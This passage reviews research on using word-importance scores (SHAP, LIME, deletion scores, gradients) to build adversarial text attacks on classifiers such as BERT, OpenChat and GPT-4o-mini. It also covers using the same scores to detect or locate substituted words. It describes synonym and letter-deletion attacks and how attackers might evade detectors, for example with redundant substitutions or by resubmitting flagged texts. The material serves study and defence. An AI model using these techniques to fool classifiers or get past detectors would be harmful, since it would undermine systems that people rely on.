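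Gniewkowski and colleagues use global rankings. They average each word's scores over a small separate set of texts, 100 for AG News and 40 for a collection of Polish Wikipedia articles, and use the same list for every text they attack. This needs no ranking queries during the attack, but it ignores context. A word such as "moving" has the same importance in every review, whether it describes a film or refers to moving house.

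To obtain scores from GPT-4o-mini, the researchers kept the instructions fixed, removed parts of the text and read the log probabilities of the possible answers through the API. The method therefore needs probabilities as well as the chosen label.

The table compares the ordinary ranking with the difference ranking on AG news. The figures are the average percentages of texts from one class that moved to a particular other class. The attack either replaced important words with synonyms or deleted letters from them.

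| Victim, edit | Ordinary ranking (%) | Difference ranking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, synonyms | 0.74 | 2.34 |
| BERT, deleted letters | 1.25 | 2.98 |
| OpenChat, synonyms | 2.65 | 2.61 |
| OpenChat, deleted letters | 3.00 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini, synonyms | 2.52 | 3.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini, deleted letters | 2.88 | 3.19 |

The difference ranking roughly tripled the success of synonym attacks on BERT, but had almost no effect on OpenChat and only a small effect on GPT-4o-mini. On the Wikipedia articles, OpenChat and GPT-4o-mini hardly ever gave the intended wrong answer with either ranking. They had classified 99% of the original articles correctly, and Gniewkowski and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on articles from this dataset.

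This experiment shows that a score should match the attacker's goal, at least for BERT. It doesn't compare SHAP with LIME, deletion scores or a random order. According to the paper's conclusion, the SHAP strategy matches the success of a brute-force search with far fewer queries, but the reported results include no query counts.

### Comparisons between whole attacks

The same research group introduced the global SHAP ranking in an earlier paper, *Do Not Trust Me* (Gniewkowski, Syga and colleagues, 2023). They report that their attack beat TextBugger, which makes small changes to important words, on four of five datasets, and TextFooler on three of five. They also asked people to check whether the altered texts kept their class. The attacks differ in how they edit words as well as how they rank them, so these results can't show that SHAP ranked the words better.

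The largest gain was on the Polish Wikipedia articles, where the attack outperformed TextFooler by more than 3,100% and TextBugger by more than 420%. The 2025 paper repeats the success rates against BERT on this dataset, which were 1.68% with synonyms and 10.89% with deleted letters. If the comparison used the higher figure, TextFooler must have succeeded on about 0.3% of the articles and TextBugger on about 2%. The gain over TextFooler would then be so large mostly because TextFooler barely worked. TextFooler was designed for English, so it may have failed for lack of good Polish synonyms.

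On AG News, the SHAP attack succeeded against BERT on 2.27% of texts when it replaced words with synonyms and 2.99% when it deleted letters. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy there to 12.5%. The two results come from different setups, and the SHAP attack keeps only altered texts with a sentence similarity of at least 95%. Still, no plausible difference between two word rankings would explain a gap this large, which shows how much the permitted edits can matter.

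*A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) provides even weaker evidence, because it does not compare LIME with another ranking method or report a success rate over a dataset. The attack ranks words with LIME, replaces the top-ranked ones with WordNet synonyms, and tests the resulting texts on several BERT-like models. The aim is for a text that fools a few of these models to also fool an unknown target.

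Its main test starts from a single negative text, "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. Poor stability." The attack produced 12 versions by changing "Poor". Of these, 11 fooled BERT, 4 fooled Funnel, 1 fooled RoBERTa and none fooled DistilBERT. One version listed as successful differs from the original only in its lowercase "p".

Other successful attacks depend on a change of meaning. Replacing "poor" with "short" in "Applicant has a poor credit history" changed the target model's prediction from negative to positive. But a short credit history isn't necessarily bad, so the new prediction may be partly justified. The examples show that LIME can find a word worth changing, but any sensible ranking would probably have picked "poor" too.

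### Study designs and model generations

The table shows what differed between the attacks or rankings that each study compared. A result is evidence about rankings if only the ranking differed, but if other things differed too, the ranking is one of several possible causes.

| Study | Victim models | What changed | SHAP algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | PolBERT, HerBERT, Polish RoBERTa | Ranking only | Library default, not named |
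| Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues | BERT, DistilRoBERTa, XLNet | Ranking and the unit replaced | Not named |
| Gao and colleagues | BERT | Mainly the ranking | None (LIME) |
| Bayer and colleagues | DistilBERT | Explanation method only, judged by training benefit | Not named |
| Gniewkowski and colleagues (2025) | BERT, OpenChat, GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary or difference score | Not named |
| Gniewkowski and colleagues (2023) | BERT | Whole attack | Not named in the 2025 account of the method |
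| *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* | BERT-like models | No comparison of rankings | None (LIME) |

None of these papers reports running KernelSHAP, so anyone repeating one of the SHAP experiments would have to guess which algorithm to use.

The comparisons of SHAP with other methods all used fine-tuned classifiers of the BERT generation, which are far smaller than today's language models. The studies also attacked Bielik 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OpenChat and GPT-4o-mini, which date from 2024 or earlier, but used only SHAP rankings to do so. None of these experiments tested a current frontier model, so how SHAP, LIME and deletion scores would compare on one is unknown.

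## Using the scores to find words an attacker has changed

Someone defending a classifier can also use importance scores to find words an attacker has replaced. The defender scores each word in a text for the class the model predicts. A replaced word that pushes the model to the wrong answer should have an unusually high score.

Detection means deciding whether someone altered the text, and localisation means deciding which words they altered. A detector can use any difference between altered and unaltered texts, so it may succeed without ranking any altered word highly.

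The scores help locate altered words only if those words get high scores, and some don't. Suppose a classifier correctly labels "Superb cast, dreadful script" as negative, and an attacker replaces "dreadful" with a rare synonym that has no effect on the model. The label changes to positive because of "superb", which the attacker never touched, so "superb" gets a high score and the synonym gets zero.

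### A detector trained on Shapley values

The idea came from computer vision. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, computed SHAP values for the internal layers of an image classifier and trained a neural network to recognise altered images from them. Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, adapted the method to text:

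1. Train a victim model, in this case a recurrent network that reads 100 tokens of each text.
2. Attack it with PWWS, which replaces influential words with synonyms until the label changes.
3. Compute a SHAP score for every token and every class, for both the original and the altered texts.
4. Train a second classifier to tell the two kinds of score list apart.

The results come from Deep SHAP, so they don't directly concern KernelSHAP. Half the texts in each dataset were altered. The table shows F1 scores for three kinds of detector and for FGWS, an earlier detector based on word frequencies.

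| Dataset | Texts | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine | FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | – |
| IMDb | 3,580 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| SST-2 | 3,162 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Yelp | 940 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 | – |

The FGWS figures come from its original paper, so the detectors didn't necessarily face the same altered texts.

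Training took a few thousand examples. On AG News, the F1 score levelled off at about 3,000 texts for the random forest and 4,000 for the neural network. (The paper's prose attributes this test to IMDb, but the test used up to 10,000 texts, more than the IMDb set contained.)

When Huber and colleagues plotted the AG News score lists in two dimensions, the unaltered texts formed four clusters, one for each topic, and most of the altered texts formed a cluster of their own. This helps explain why fairly simple detectors worked. But the pattern is in the whole list of scores, and the study didn't measure whether the altered words had the highest scores.

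The detectors transferred poorly between datasets. One trained on IMDb had an F1 score of 0.56 on SST-2, and one trained on SST-2 had 0.42 on IMDb, where random guessing would give about 0.50. The detector trained on Yelp did better, with 0.71 on IMDb and 0.66 on SST-2. Huber and colleagues tested only one attack and one type of victim model, and they warn that the method may not catch attacks that paraphrase whole sentences.

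### Detection with deletion scores

Two of the same researchers took part in a second study that year, which replaced Shapley values with a form of deletion score. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, hide one word at a time behind an unknown-word token and record the margin

$$m_i = f_{y^*}(X_{\setminus w_i}) - \max_{y \neq y^*} f_y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

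where $f_y$ is the model's logit for class $y$ and $y^*$ is the class it predicts for the full text. A negative margin means that hiding the word changes the label. The word with the lowest margin has the highest deletion score, if the score measures the fall in the margin.

In one example, an attack on a negative film review changed "worst trash" to "tough trash" and "sick joke" to "silly joke", and the model then labelled the review positive.

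| Word hidden | Margin in the original | Margin in the altered text |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Hiding either altered word, "tough" or "silly", restores the correct label, so the scores can be used to locate both. But the attack also changed the scores of words it didn't alter. Hiding "absolutely" lowers the margin by 0.03 in the original text and by 3.23 in the altered one. A detector could therefore learn to recognize altered text by how sensitive the margin is to hiding words in general, without identifying which words were changed.

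Mosca and colleagues' detector receives the margins as a sorted list, without the words' positions. They trained it on 3,000 IMDb reviews, half of them altered by PWWS to fool DistilBERT, and it reached an F1 score of 0.92. Without retraining, it scored 0.93 on AG News and 0.94 against TextFooler on IMDb. With BERT as the attacked model, it scored 0.96 against TextFooler on Yelp.

It was weakest on single-sentence film reviews, with scores between 0.69 and 0.74. It caught 90% of the reviews altered by a genetic attack, with an F1 score of 0.70. These figures imply that it also flagged about half or more of the unaltered reviews.

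Transfer was much better here than in Huber and colleagues' work. Sorting the scores may have helped, because a sorted list doesn't depend on where the important words fall in a text. The victim models also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that deletion scores are better than Shapley values for detection.

### Guided Perturbation Sensitivity

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025), accepted for AAAI 2026, measures changes inside the model instead of changes in its output. GPS ranks the words of a text by importance, then masks each of the top 20 in turn and measures how far the text's embedding moves, in cosine distance. The embedding is the average of the last layer's token vectors. A small recurrent network takes the importance scores and the distances in text order and classifies the text as an attack or not.

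The study compared four ways of ranking words: gradient length, attention rollout, Grad-SAM (which combines gradients and attention), and random choice. An appendix adds Integrated Gradients for one combination of dataset, victim model and attack. The study did not test Shapley values or deletion scores, so it gives no evidence about how well either would work.

The victim models were RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and the texts came from AG News, IMDb and Yelp. The table averages detection accuracy over the six combinations of model and dataset. DeepWordBug makes small spelling changes, while the other two attacks replace words.

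| Ranking | BERT-Attack (%) | TextFooler (%) | DeepWordBug (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 83.2 | 89.4 | 92.9 |
| Grad-SAM | 79.6 | 85.1 | 89.3 |
| Attention rollout | 72.5 | 79.3 | 85.4 |
| Random | 71.0 | 78.3 | 83.4 |

The gradient version's overall average accuracy was 88.5%, consistent with Tuck and Verma's description of over 85%. But 5 of its 18 results were below 85%, all of them against BERT-Attack, and the lowest was 75.5%.

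The random ranking still detected attacks with an average accuracy of 77.5%. Masking a randomly chosen word moved the embedding about 1.9 times as far in altered texts as in unaltered ones, nearly the same ratio as for words with large gradients. Altered texts are sensitive to the masking of many words the attacker didn't change, as with "absolutely" in the film review.

A good ranking does help, and gradients were also best at locating the altered words. For Yelp reviews with up to six altered words, the 20 words with the largest gradients included more than 80% of the altered ones. Tuck and Verma then tested whether the rankings that located altered words best also gave the best detection, and found that this depended on the dataset and the attack. The rank correlation was 0.90 on AG News and 0.72 on Yelp, but only 0.25 on IMDb, where it was not statistically significant. By attack, it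 was 0.66 for BERT-Attack, 0.52 for TextFooler and −0.10 for DeepWordBug.

GPS needs labelled examples of attacks for training, and the gradient version needs access to the model's internals. A detector trained on Yelp worked almost as well on IMDb, with an F1 score of 0.88. One trained only on DeepWordBug's spelling changes scored 0.65 on BERT-Attack, down from 0.94.

### Locating substituted words with EnsembleSHAP

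*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) directly addresses localisation for an ensemble classifier. The classifier makes many copies of a text, keeps a random subset of the words in each and masks the rest. An ordinary model, the base model, labels every copy, and the classifier outputs the most common label. Security researchers use such ensembles because an attacker who changes a few words affects only the copies that keep those words. In the main experiments, each text had 1,000 copies, and each copy kept a fifth of the words.

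Running KernelSHAP on this ensemble would be very expensive. Every coalition would need its own 1,000 copies, so 1,000 coalitions would take a million queries to the base model. EnsembleSHAP makes no further queries, because it reuses the votes that produced the prediction. For a text of $d$ words, word $i$ gets the score

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\,P\bigl(\text{the copy votes for the predicted label} \mid \text{the copy contains word } i\bigr)$$

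These scores add up to the winning label's share of the votes. Wang and Jia prove that they also rank the words in the same order as the ensemble's Shapley values, provided that a coalition too small to fill a copy counts as a random guess. This is because, at every coalition size, a word's total marginal contribution depends only on how many winning copies contain the word, and rises with that number. In practice the scores come from a sample of copies, so noise can still change the order.

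The ensemble can rank words differently from the base model. When each copy of "Superb moving debut" contains one word, "superb" and "moving" get positive votes and "debut" gets a negative one, so "superb" and "moving" tie for first place. When each copy contains two words, all three votes are positive and all three words tie. The base model's Shapley values, computed from labels, put "debut" last in both cases.

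Wang and Jia tested localisation by attacking BERT-based ensembles with TextFooler and listing the ten highest-scoring words in each misclassified text. Recall is the share of altered words that appear in the list, and precision is the share of listed words that were altered. The Shapley and LIME baselines explain the base model and use the same number of queries as the ensemble.

| Measure and dataset | Shapley (%) | EnsembleSHAP (%) | LIME (%) |
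|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, SST-2 | 86.4 | 84.2 | 57.3 |
| Recall, AG News | 52.3 | 52.9 | 26.2 |
| Recall, IMDb | 24.3 | 29.4 | 6.1 |
| Precision, SST-2 | 23.6 | 23.1 | 14.6 |
| Precision, AG News | 43.4 | 43.6 | 24.7 |
| Precision, IMDb | 24.5 | 34.0 | 6.8 |

The low precision on SST-2 is unavoidable, since the attack changed an average of only 2.5 words per sentence and the list always has ten. Recall is high partly because SST-2 sentences have only about 21 words, so ten words picked at random would include 48% of the altered ones. Shapley values did far better than chance, and LIME only slightly better. On IMDb the attack changed 14 words on average, so a list of ten could not include them all.

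EnsembleSHAP clearly beat the Shapley baseline only on IMDb, and sampling noise in the baseline is a likely reason. With 1,000 queries, the baseline's permutation method can sample about 48 random word orders for a 21-word sentence, but fewer than five for a 215-word review. KernelSHAP itself was tested only on unaltered texts, so the localisation experiment supports using Shapley values to find changed words but doesn't show how well KernelSHAP would estimate those values.

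TextFooler also made the altered words easier to find. It chose which words to replace by their deletion scores on the base model, so a ranking computed on that model may find them partly because they occupy influential positions. Wang and Jia also switched off the sentence-similarity check to help the attack succeed. One news item about the Chicago Board Options Exchange came out as "The boodle gameboard alternative Exchange aforesaid Tues its manager", where a human reader could find most of the substitutions without any scores.

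On IMDb, the attacker had not changed about two thirds of EnsembleSHAP's ten highest-scoring words. Yet deleting the highest-scoring tenth of the words changed the ensemble's label in 98% of the altered reviews, compared with 84.5% for the Shapley baseline. The scores are good at finding words that support the wrong prediction, but many of those words were already in the original review. The scores are therefore enough to understand the mistake but not to restore the original text.

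Every text has ten highest-scoring words, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. The precision and recall figures cover only texts already known to contain a successful attack, so a defender would first need a separate detector to identify those texts.

### Attackers who expect a detector

The first three detectors were trained and tested on attacks designed only to fool the classifier. Attacks such as PWWS and TextFooler stop as soon as the label changes, which tends to leave the text close to the decision boundary. That is probably why hiding one altered word so often restores the original label.

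An attacker who expects a detector can substitute more words than the attack needs. Suppose "superb" and "moving" in the three-word review were both substitutions and either was enough for a positive label. Their deletion scores would rank them below the unchanged word "debut", but their Shapley values would still rank them first. Shapley values can therefore expose redundant substitutions that deletion scores miss, though none of these studies tests this advantage. They wouldn't help find the substitution when an attacker replaced "dreadful" with a neutral word, because the neutral word's Shapley value is zero too.

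A simpler option for an attacker who can query the detector is to discard any altered text it flags and try another. Wang and Jia consider a related threat, the explanation-preserving attack, which changes the prediction while keeping the altered words' scores low. For their ensemble, they prove a lower bound on how many altered words must appear among the highest-scoring ones under any attack that changes no more than a set number of words.

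A 20-word sentence with four words per copy shows how the guarantee works. Suppose there are two classes, 60% of the copies vote for the correct label, and the attacker changes one word. To overturn the result, at least a tenth of all copies must switch to the wrong label. Only copies that contain the altered word can switch, and they make up a fifth of the total, so at least half of them must. If 40% of them voted for the wrong label before the attack, at least 90% do afterwards. Any other word shares only 3 in 19 of its copies with the altered word, so if 40% of its copies voted for the wrong label before, at most 56% do afterwards. The altered word therefore has the highest share of wrong votes and ranks first.

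The guarantee is weaker if the words start out unequal. If only 5% of the copies containing the altered word had voted for the wrong label, that figure might rise to just 55%, which other words could match. Wang and Jia identify altering such a word as the attacker's best strategy, and replacing "dreadful" is an example. The bound also weakens when the attacker can change more words or when the original vote was close.

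Calculating the bound requires the votes on the original text, so a defender who receives only the altered version can't do it. The defender can estimate in advance how often the guarantee would hold on typical texts, but can't check whether it holds for a particular suspicious one. For these calculations, Wang and Jia used 10,000 copies per text and a confidence level of 99%. The ensemble also loses some accuracy on unaltered text because its base model sees only a fifth of the words at a time. It classified 79% of unaltered SST-2 sentences correctly.
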